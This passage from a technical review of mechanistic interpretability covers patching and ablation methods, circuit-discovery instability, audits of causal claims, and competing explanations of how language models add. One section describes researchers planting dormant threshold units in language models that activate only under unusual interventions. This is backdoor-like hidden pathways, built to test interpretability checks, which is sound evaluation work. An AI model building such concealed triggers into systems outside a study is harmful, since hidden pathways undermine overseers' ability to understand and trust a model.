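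However, a direction can be right even if patching it has a much larger effect than patching the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect, 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole state. Their other evidence for it came from what was already known about the heads that write and read the signal. Comparing a direction with the whole state corrects an exaggerated effect size, but it doesn't show which variable the direction carries.

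### Backup pathways and missed causes

Interventions can also make a component that matters look irrelevant. Earlier sections described overdetermination, in which two pathways are both active and either is enough to produce the output. Compensation is a related problem in which a second pathway becomes active only after a researcher disables the first. McGrath and colleagues reported it in large language models in 2023 and named it the hydra effect. As Makelov and colleagues describe the result, later components that are normally dormant take over when researchers ablate an earlier one, which then appears less important than it is.

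Aaron Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) that this is a general weakness of counterfactual tests. Such a test treats something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle and the first stone breaks it. Without the first stone, the second would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the test wrongly implies that the first throw did not cause the break. The test likewise misses any network component that has a backup.

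Mueller's other concern is that counterfactual dependence is not always transitive. Suppose a head raises an activation from 1 to 2, and a later component outputs "yes" if this activation is above 0 and "no" otherwise. The activation depends on the head, and the answer depends on the activation, since setting it to 0 would change the answer to "no". But removing the head leaves the activation at 1 and the answer at "yes". A diagram assembled from separately tested links would show a path from the head to the answer, even though the head does not affect the answer.

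Compensation is easier to detect than overdetermination. A researcher can remove the first component while holding all later components at their usual activations, so that no backup can respond. The resulting change in output shows the first component's direct contribution. However, this combination of activations never occurs in a normal run, so the result may not reflect how the model usually works. Detecting overdetermination requires removing several components at once, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly.

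Components can also matter only as a group. Wu and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for name position in the attention heads of GPT-2's layer 8 (counting from 0). Each head scored 0% by itself, the two most important heads together scored below 20%, and the output of the whole attention block scored about 48%. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time would have concluded that none carried the information.

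The direction of a patch matters for the same reason. Researchers can insert an activation from a normal run into a run on an altered input to see if it restores the answer, or insert one from the altered run into the normal run to see if it destroys the answer. The first experiment tests whether a component is sufficient, and the second whether it is necessary, given the state of the rest of the model. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the answer, restoring one brings the answer back, but disrupting one has no effect. If the model needs both, disrupting one destroys the answer, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Joshi and colleagues recommend doing both experiments, since papers often report only one and then call the component "the mechanism".

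*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of the first kind, from a small version of Mamba, a non-transformer language model. Restoring one state in a late layer, at the position where the model gives its answer, nearly restored the right prediction even though the rest of the input was corrupted, so that state was close to sufficient for the answer. Removing a single direction from such a state would not show that the direction was necessary, because other directions might carry the same information.

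### What to put in place of a removed activation

Joshi and colleagues state the claim that a component is necessary as a counterfactual: the output would have been different if the component had been set to zero on the same input. A researcher can check this by running the network with the component set to zero. But the result can depend on the replacement value, and Wang and colleagues preferred the mean activation because zero gave noisy results.

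Suppose one number in a head's output is 9 when the repeated name comes first and 11 when it comes second. Setting it to 0 removes both the information about position and a constant contribution of about 10, so either loss could cause a failure. Replacing the number with its mean, 10, keeps the constant, but, like 0, 10 is a value the head never produces. Resampled ablation instead uses the value from another randomly chosen input. This is always a value the head does produce, 9 or 11, but half the time it is the same as the original value, and otherwise it conflicts with what the rest of the network has computed about the sentence.

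Zero ablation tests whether the model depends on anything a component outputs. Mean ablation tests whether it depends on how the output varies between inputs. Resampled ablation tests whether it matters that the output comes from this input rather than another, and the result depends on which other inputs the researcher includes. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) mentions two more elaborate approaches. Causal scrubbing resamples activations to keep the network close to its normal states. Optimal ablation searches for the replacement value that causes the least distortion. This gives a conservative estimate of the component's importance, because any remaining damage is hard to attribute to a poor choice of replacement.

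No single replacement value is correct for every purpose. If the explanation is about name position, the closest match is the head's output on a sentence that differs only in name position. If the claim is that the model could do without the head altogether, even zero may be reasonable. A report that a component is "necessary" is incomplete unless it states the replacement value.

### Activations that no input produces

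All of these interventions can put a network into states it never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that this is almost unavoidable when researchers replace some coordinates and keep others. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. With enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The paper also found that three common techniques move language models' activations away from their normal distribution: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them,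 and distributed alignment search.

The paper calls a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in ways that the experiment doesn't measure. In the toy network with three units, patching the third unit alone is harmless because the mismatch is in a unit that doesn't affect the output, while patching the first two is pernicious. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim being tested, since one that doesn't affect the network's output may still invalidate a claim about what a particular intermediate layer does with its input. Penalising departures during the search reduced both kinds, but the paper leaves open how to tell them apart.

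Some researchers check how far an intervention has moved the activations. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how Google's Gemma 3 states its confidence in its answers, compared activations before and after three kinds of intervention. The interventions changed the activations' directions and lengths no more than these normally vary between prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automates a similar check. It flags a patched activation that lies unusually far from the normal ones, and labels it pernicious if the patch also had a sizeable effect on the output. But a successful patch through the normal pathway would also have a sizeable effect, so this rule can't distinguish the two cases.

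Liu and Chen tested such checks directly by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit computes

$$a(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$$

where $x$ is the state entering a later layer, $u$ is a chosen direction, and the threshold $b$ is slightly higher than $u \cdot x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at 0 on all of them, and the model's behaviour doesn't change. If an intervention pushes the state past the threshold, the unit becomes active and pushes the model towards an answer. The researchers could switch the planted units off and repeat any intervention. If a successful intervention then failed, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

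They ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between singular and plural verbs and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". They tested how well various measures picked out successes that used the wrong mechanism, meaning those that depended on planted units. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. Distance from the nearest normal activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never above 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to be closer to normal activations than genuine ones. Checking that activations have stayed near their normal range, as the Gemma study did, is weak protection against such successes. That study also had better evidence, since the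 effect appeared at one position in the text although the interventions had shifted activations about as much at others.

Liu and Chen's alternative forces every neuron after the intervention to stay within the range it has on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. This test scored at least 0.82 for pathways that push single neurons outside their normal range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, scoring 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. A refined version that also measures combinations did better in some models but was close to chance in others.

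Search methods readily found the planted pathways. When the researchers ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task, in models with the easily visible kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. This doesn't show how common such pathways are in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen had made theirs strong and placed them where a search could find them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. On the verb task, the search sometimes succeeded in this model even when the researchers barred it from the directions that normally carry the signal, and about 30% of those successes depended on out-of-range neurons. The low figures for the other models suggest that successful interventions on them rarely use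 the most obvious kind of hidden pathway, but the method would miss many of the less obvious ones.

### Audits of published claims

Two groups have examined how often published papers claim more than their experiments support. Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. They used one language model for the main classification and others to check it. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher rung than the method reached, or 47% if conventional phrases such as "the circuit" do not count. Claims hedged with phrases like "may encode" were not placed on a lower rung. The figures cover more than counterfactual claims. The scheme puts "the circuit" on the third rung because the phrase implies that there is only one, but elsewhere the paper treats uniqueness as separate from the ladder. The study is therefore better read as measuring ambiguous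 wording than false findings.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether papers state the assumptions under which an experiment supports its causal conclusion, such as the assumption that patching doesn't activate a dormant pathway. None of the 10 papers in their first sample had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed some of them, and four stated none. Five of the 10 treated a measure such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separating the measure from the assumptions, and three more did so in part. None of the 30 papers in a second sample had a section on the assumptions either.

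Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand to cover several research areas and venues, so these counts are not estimates for the field. One person coded the first sample. Two people coded the second, using only each paper's title, abstract and details such as venue and year. An abstract would hardly ever show whether a paper has a section on assumptions, so finding none in the 30 papers adds little to finding none in the first 10. The two coders also agreed only weakly on whether a paper disclosed assumptions in some form (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how their disagreements are resolved, between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers count as substituting a measure of success for an assumption.

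A paper without such a section may still have considered the problem. For example, Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion tests whether their circuit leaves out parts that the model uses, which is close to one of the assumptions that Lin and Liu list.

Lin and Liu want authors to say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and what kind of evidence identifies the cause. They want the main text to number the assumptions, test at least one or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They follow the example of economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused an outcome have to defend the assumptions behind the claim. This gave critics in economics something specific to challenge, though it did not end disputes.

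One objection is that interpretability is engineering, and that a method only has to work. Lin and Liu reply that their rule applies only to papers that use causal language. Joshi and colleagues attribute to Neel Nanda and others a more developed view, that researchers should judge methods by how well they do on practical test tasks, not by whether they recover a model's true structure. They answer that success on a test task is useful elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and then fail in use. That reply is fair when someone wants to rely on a method under new conditions, but weaker when the practical task can be tested under the conditions that matter.

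Others may think the field is too young for formal rules. Lin and Liu respond that they prescribe no particular theory of causation and only ask authors to state what their experiments already assume. They concede more to the worry that assumption sections would become boilerplate, and suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that could fail and results that would expose the failure. Even a conscientious author would have trouble supplying such a test for pathways that use only normal neuron values in unusual combinations, since Liu and Chen found no reliable way to detect these pathways.

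## Whether circuit searches in language models find one mechanism

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one Wang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In their account, the model discards the repeated name ("John" in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to") and outputs the other. They used path patching to look for the attention heads responsible. Path patching is a form of interchange intervention that changes what one component sends to another while leaving its other connections alone.

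Three classes of head do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where.
- S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) act at the end of the prompt. They pick up this record and steer later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads also act at the end. They attend to the earlier names, now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to.

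The evidence for the last class, the name mover heads, was fairly direct. They gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. When the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended to a single name, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four further classes bring the total to 26 heads. Two of these classes provide another way of recording the repeated name. Negative name mover heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and backup name mover heads take over the copying if a researcher disables the main ones.

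The gap between the two names' logits fell by 0.46 from its normal 3.56 when the output of every head outside the 26-head circuit was replaced by its average, so the circuit kept 87% of the gap. The MLP blocks still ran normally, and the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with a large part of the network that the explanation doesn't cover.

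Wang and colleagues also found that the wrong circuit can score highly. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's gap. To test for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared their behaviour. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original gap.

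### Retests of the indirect object circuit

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured the same circuit's faithfulness in several reasonable ways. They varied whether they ablated connections or whole heads, whether replacement activations came from single sentences or averages, and whether they ablated at every token position or only at those outside the circuit. Some combinations gave scores above 100%, where the circuit scored the right name further above the wrong one than the full model does, and others gave scores below 0%, where it scored the wrong name higher. Ablating connections at particular positions, which is closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gave a median score well above 100%.

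A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing by the model's result. Suppose the model's logit gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's gap is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the model's gives 80%, but averaging the percentages for each sentence (50% and 200%) gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores also varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

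Some of these choices change the task a circuit is tested on, as well as its score. A circuit tested with averages over three-name sentences only has to choose the right name, while one tested with zeros also has to determine that a name is needed. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in a compiled Tracr transformer that calculates what share of the tokens so far are "x". One connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same for every input, so the circuit needs it under zero ablation but not under resampling. Three search methods, adjusted to work on connections, recovered the true circuit perfectly when the search used the same kind of ablation as the definition of the right answer. Earlier researchers had used one kind for the search and the other for the definition, and had concluded that the methods failed in such transformers.

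In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the usual criteria for a circuit into statistical tests of whether it preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains anything unnecessary. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that the indirect object circuit can fail systematically on some ordinary inputs.

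### How automated searches choose a circuit

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, so most recent studies use a program. One of the first, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output. For each connection in turn, it replaces the value the connection carries with the value from a corrupted input, such as a sentence with different names. If the model's output probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC leaves the connection out of the circuit. Otherwise it restores the connection.

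This requires a separate test for every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient can be misleading when the change is large, so a refinement called EAP-IG averages it over several points between the corrupted input and the original. The estimated importance of a connection $e$ is

$$s(e) = (\tilde{a}_e - a_e) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g_j$$

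where $a_e$ and $\tilde{a}_e$ are what the connection carries on the original and corrupted inputs, and $g_j$ is the gradient at the $j$-th of $m$ points. The researcher keeps the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 5%. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections to keep.

All of these are shortcuts, because nobody can try every circuit. In the usual description of GPT-2 small, about 32,500 connections link its heads, MLP blocks, input and output. These connections have about $2^{32{,}500}$ possible subsets, a number with almost 9,800 digits. Even checking one proposed circuit can take too much computation. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion applies to every subset of the circuit's 26 heads. There are about 67 million of these, and each would need testing on many sentences. They called this computationally intractable and tested a sample. Full access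 to the network lets a researcher run any one of these tests but does not reduce how many are needed.

Redundancy makes search shortcuts such as ACDC unreliable. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. If ACDC tests head A first, removing it doesn't change the answer, so ACDC leaves it out. Head B is then essential, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tests B first, it keeps A instead. Either circuit produces the answer, but neither shows that the model has two routes to it.

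In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found this kind of dependence in GPT-2. They ran ACDC on the indirect object task several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The circuits had 353 connections on average, but only 174 appeared in all of them. EAP doesn't depend on order, but its circuits changed when the researchers put different names in the sentences.

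### Overlap between methods and between tasks

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits across six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, identifying indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours named in the prompt, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. They used five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The task's circuit included every component they selected in at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as components, and once with individual MLP neurons.

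A circuit is consistent if the same parts recur from example to example, and specific if ablating it harms performance on its own task more than ablating another task's circuit does. When circuits found with EAP-IG were tested for both properties, the results were almost opposite at the two scales.

| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
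| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A second search method, relevance patching, gave the same contrast. But the two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (the number of heads and blocks in both circuits divided by the number in at least one). EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did.

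Part of the 0.56 arises because there are few large components to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so the top 10% for each example is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the EAP-IG circuits. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were also MLP blocks. Ablating a whole block removes everything it contributes, so two tasks could depend on the same block but use different information from it. Li and Subramani's results are good evidence that circuits of whole blocks cannot isolate what a model does for one task, but they don't show that the model handles all six tasks the same way.

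Building circuits from smaller parts did not solve the problem. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged, which was an exception to the general pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani also tried circuits of sparse autoencoder latents, which were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

### Two circuits with almost nothing in common

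Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for circuits that differ. After finding one, they ran the search again with a penalty for reusing its connections. They also required each circuit to work with all connections outside it set to zero. For the indirect object task, they found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both ranked the right name higher on every test sentence, yet they shared only 96 connections. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, 20 searches from different random starting points found circuits with only 20 connections in common.

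They conclude that a model has many distinct mechanisms for the same task, all active in normal operation, but their own measurements make this doubtful. When they removed only the first circuit's connections, accuracy was 46.2%, no better than guessing, even though the network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. If the two mechanisms were separate, the second should still have been able to do the task. The 96 shared connections may be essential, or the rest of the network may interfere once the first circuit is gone. Either way, the two circuits are not independent in the way that the two heads in the ACDC example are.

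Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, circuits with little overlap must exist. Each connection adds something to the final score, and a large network has so many subsets of connections that some must add up to nearly the same total. If three connections contribute 3, 2 and 1, and the right answer needs a total above 2, the first alone is enough and so are the other two together. In a normal run, the model adds all three. A search can therefore find two circuits even though the model computes only one sum, so the theorem explains the experimental result without requiring several mechanisms.

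The circuits also differ less when they have to reproduce more of the model's output. Using another method, Edge Pruning, Chen and colleagues compared circuits that only had to favour the right name with circuits that had to match the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.064 in the first case and 0.34 in the second. Much of the variety therefore comes from judging circuits only by the choice between two names.

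### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues also found circuits that had different connections but performed equally well, but they interpret these as samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. Their task required models to copy from earlier in a sequence. After A B C D, some unrelated words and then A B C, the model should output D. They varied only how common the words were in the training data. They used ACDC on each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits for each of four frequency bands and three for a mixed control, for a total of 75.

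The circuits seemed to specialise when compared by their connections. In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. In the largest model, the overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Even circuits from repeated searches within one band therefore shared well under half of their connections, which shows how unstable the search is.

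The researchers then tested whether the differences affect behaviour. They started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others, so the added connections helped almost equally on all bands. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap left by the connections common to all five. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

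This argument needs a check that the method can detect two mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token. One rule was to copy from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP blocks. Circuits in these six models had an overlap of 0.79 for the same rule and 0.21 for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect a difference this large, but two mechanisms in a pretrained language model might be much less separate.

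Another of their tests is weaker than it looks. They transplanted activations between runs on common and rare words, and in all but the smallest model, the output switched to the source run's answer at least 94% of the time. But the transplants worked best in the later layers, at the position where the model gives its answer. The activations there may already contain the answer, so a transplant could succeed regardless of how the model arrived at it.

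The study also shows that testing whole components can easily inflate a circuit's score. Many researchers select individual connections but then test components, so if the circuit includes one connection from a head, they keep all of that head's outgoing connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared the two ways of testing on the connections common to all five conditions. In the largest model, these connections scored about 12% when tested alone and about 97% when all outgoing connections from the same components stayed on. These scores are for the shared connections, not for complete circuits.

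### Several mechanisms under one task name

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found the opposite problem, in which one circuit combines several mechanisms. They searched for a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using an equal mix of addition prompts and entity-binding prompts, which list objects in boxes and ask what one box contains. Their faithfulness score is 1 if the circuit matches the full model and 0 if it does no better than an empty circuit.

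| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture did well on both tasks, although the circuit for each task was nearly useless for the other. Almost all of its connections also appeared in the two separate circuits: 28% in both, 15% in the addition circuit only, and 55% in the entity-binding circuit only. A researcher who thought of the mixture as one task would have found a faithful circuit and no sign that it combined two mechanisms.

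The same could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, such as using three people instead of two, or passive sentences instead of active ones. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in up to three models. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it scored worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the random variation in test scores.

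| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one variant may need everything the other needs and something more. The totals also depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs. In one model, a circuit for questions about the first listed object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

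Rai and colleagues estimated random variation from the test examples and did not repeat the search, so unstable searches could in principle explain such failures. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their search, the runs found different connections, but each circuit still worked on the other runs' test data. This makes instability less likely to be the full explanation.

The two studies agree where their tasks are alike. Sequence completion is a copying task much like the one Bayat Makou and colleagues used, and all nine pairs of sequence-completion circuits transferred in both directions. A model may well copy common and rare words by the same method, yet have several methods for retrieving an object from a list. There is therefore no general answer to whether language models use one mechanism or many, and a difference in connections between circuits isn't enough to decide the question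 for a particular task. In Rai and colleagues' data, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

Transfer is better evidence, but the mixture experiment shows that a circuit working on two kinds of input may contain either one mechanism for both or a separate mechanism for each. To distinguish these cases, Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before searching for circuits. They used a standard method to cluster examples by which connections scored highly, then found a circuit for each cluster. The clusters largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. In four of those pairs, different circuits also clearly worked on different variants, compared with two when the examples were grouped randomly. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than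 random groups, so the method can suggest where to look for a second mechanism but cannot confirm one.

### From a circuit to an algorithm

A circuit supports the claim that its components are sufficient or necessary for a behaviour under a stated ablation. In the indirect object circuit, 26 heads preserve 87% of the average logit gap on sentences from 15 templates when the MLP blocks are left intact and the other heads are replaced by averages over three-name sentences. This does not establish what intermediate results the model computes or the order of its steps. A circuit can also be sufficient in isolation for reasons that have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour.

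One of Chen and colleagues' circuits has only three connections, which lead from the input to the first MLP block, from there to one attention head, and from that head to the output. With everything else set to zero, it picks the right name 86.7% of the time. The head is number 7 in layer 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as a negative name mover. In the full model, it attends mainly to "Mary", the right answer, and lowers that name's score.

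The three-connection circuit probably cuts off the information that normally directs the head's attention. Without that information, the head attends to all positions equally and lowers the score of every name it attends to. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the score for "John" falls further and "Mary" ends up with the higher score. If so, the circuit solves the task by crude counting, using a head that normally has nearly the opposite effect.

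Chen and colleagues also looked for circuits that avoid these three connections. They found none that worked well on the full task, but they found separate circuits that worked well for sentences where the right name comes first and for sentences where it comes second. They take this as evidence that the three connections are not essential. But within each group the right name is always in the same place, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

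Wang and colleagues had better grounds for proposing an algorithm, because they also tested what information the heads pass on. The record of the repeated name could contain the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name in the sentence"). They replaced the output of the heads that create this record with output from other sentences. Changing the position but not the name produced at least 88% of the drop in the logit gap caused by disrupting the S-inhibition heads, whereas changing the name but not the position had less than 8% of that effect. The record therefore mostly encodes the name's position, which the description of the model as removing duplicated names leaves out. Both descriptions are consistent with the same 26 heads and the same score of 87%, and only the experiment on the heads' output could distinguish them.

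## Rival explanations of how language models add

Addition is a good test case for algorithmic explanations because several research groups have studied it in the same or similar models. The correct answers are known, and a researcher can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The groups still describe the models' method very differently: as a large collection of narrow rules, as rotation around circles, and as parallel estimates of a sum's size and its last digit.

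### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic by a general method or by memorising answers, and concluded that they do neither. They studied Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B, and GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion. In these models, each number up to some limit is a single token, so the models don't receive its digits separately.

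Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position, where MLP blocks compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, probes could detect the answer at that position only from layer 16 onwards. The circuit formed by these heads and MLP blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96, measured by the correct answer's logit. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

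The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activation for every pair of numbers, and many plots had a recognisable pattern. For "226 − 68 =", one active neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. If another neuron raises the logits of numbers ending in 8, the two together most strongly promote 158, 168 and 178. Further neurons then have to separate these three, so the model can reach 158 without any single neuron computing it.

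Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics. They sorted 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation into types they had defined by eye, such as "the first number is even". Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that type's rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. These ablations show that the neurons matter on the prompts where their patterns suggest they should. They are weaker evidence that the rules are unrelated, because ablating neurons in one organised scheme could give the same results.

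### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a scheme in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They started from how the models represent numbers. The activations for a number $a$ are well approximated by a fixed matrix multiplied by nine values: $a$ itself, and

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\ \sin\!\left(\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

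Each period $T$ gives a circle on which numbers that differ by $T$ share the same point. The linear term $a$ stretches the circles along a line into a helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in only the helix approximation of the right number's activations. This raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the complete activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose approximation of the same size. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the result is not due to a helix being flexible enough to fit any data.

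Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by the clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had found in small networks trained on modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the helices for the two numbers being added to the final position. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the helix for the sum, and later blocks convert it into an answer.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
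|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it is 95 or 195 |

The linear part of the helix can distinguish 95 from 195. The smaller circles help because neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so a little noise there could turn 95 into 94.

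The account also fits GPT-J's mistakes. Its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If all four circles scored candidates equally by the cosine of their angular distance from a total of 95, then 95 would score 4.00, 85 and 105 would score 3.81, and 94 and 96 would score only 1.12. A failure to carry could also explain answers that are 10 too low, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits required a carry.

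Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition itself, the step that combines two helices into a third. They also found that the helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and suggested that the clock may be one of several methods working together.

### Parallel paths in Claude

Anthropic described a third method in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) and *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) trace how the model computes 36 + 59 through "features", units that are active on a recognisable kind of input.

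When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" activate a feature for sums near 92. A second path determines the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for sums ending in 5. If "near 92" covers 88 to 97, then 95 is the only number that fits both.

Ameisen and colleagues call the 6-and-9 feature a lookup table feature and explain why something like it is needed. A simple neuron adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let $f(a,b)$ be this total when the inputs from $a$ and $b$ simply add. Then

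$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

Suppose a neuron adds a separate contribution from each number and is active when the total is positive. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are made up of the same four contributions as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the neuron is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it cannot stand for "the sum is 5". A model needs an intermediate step to get from two numbers to a general property of their sum.

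The researchers checked the paths by reversing the sign of chosen features in Claude itself. Suppressing "ends in 6" left the size estimate mostly intact and changed the answer to 98, as if Claude had added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

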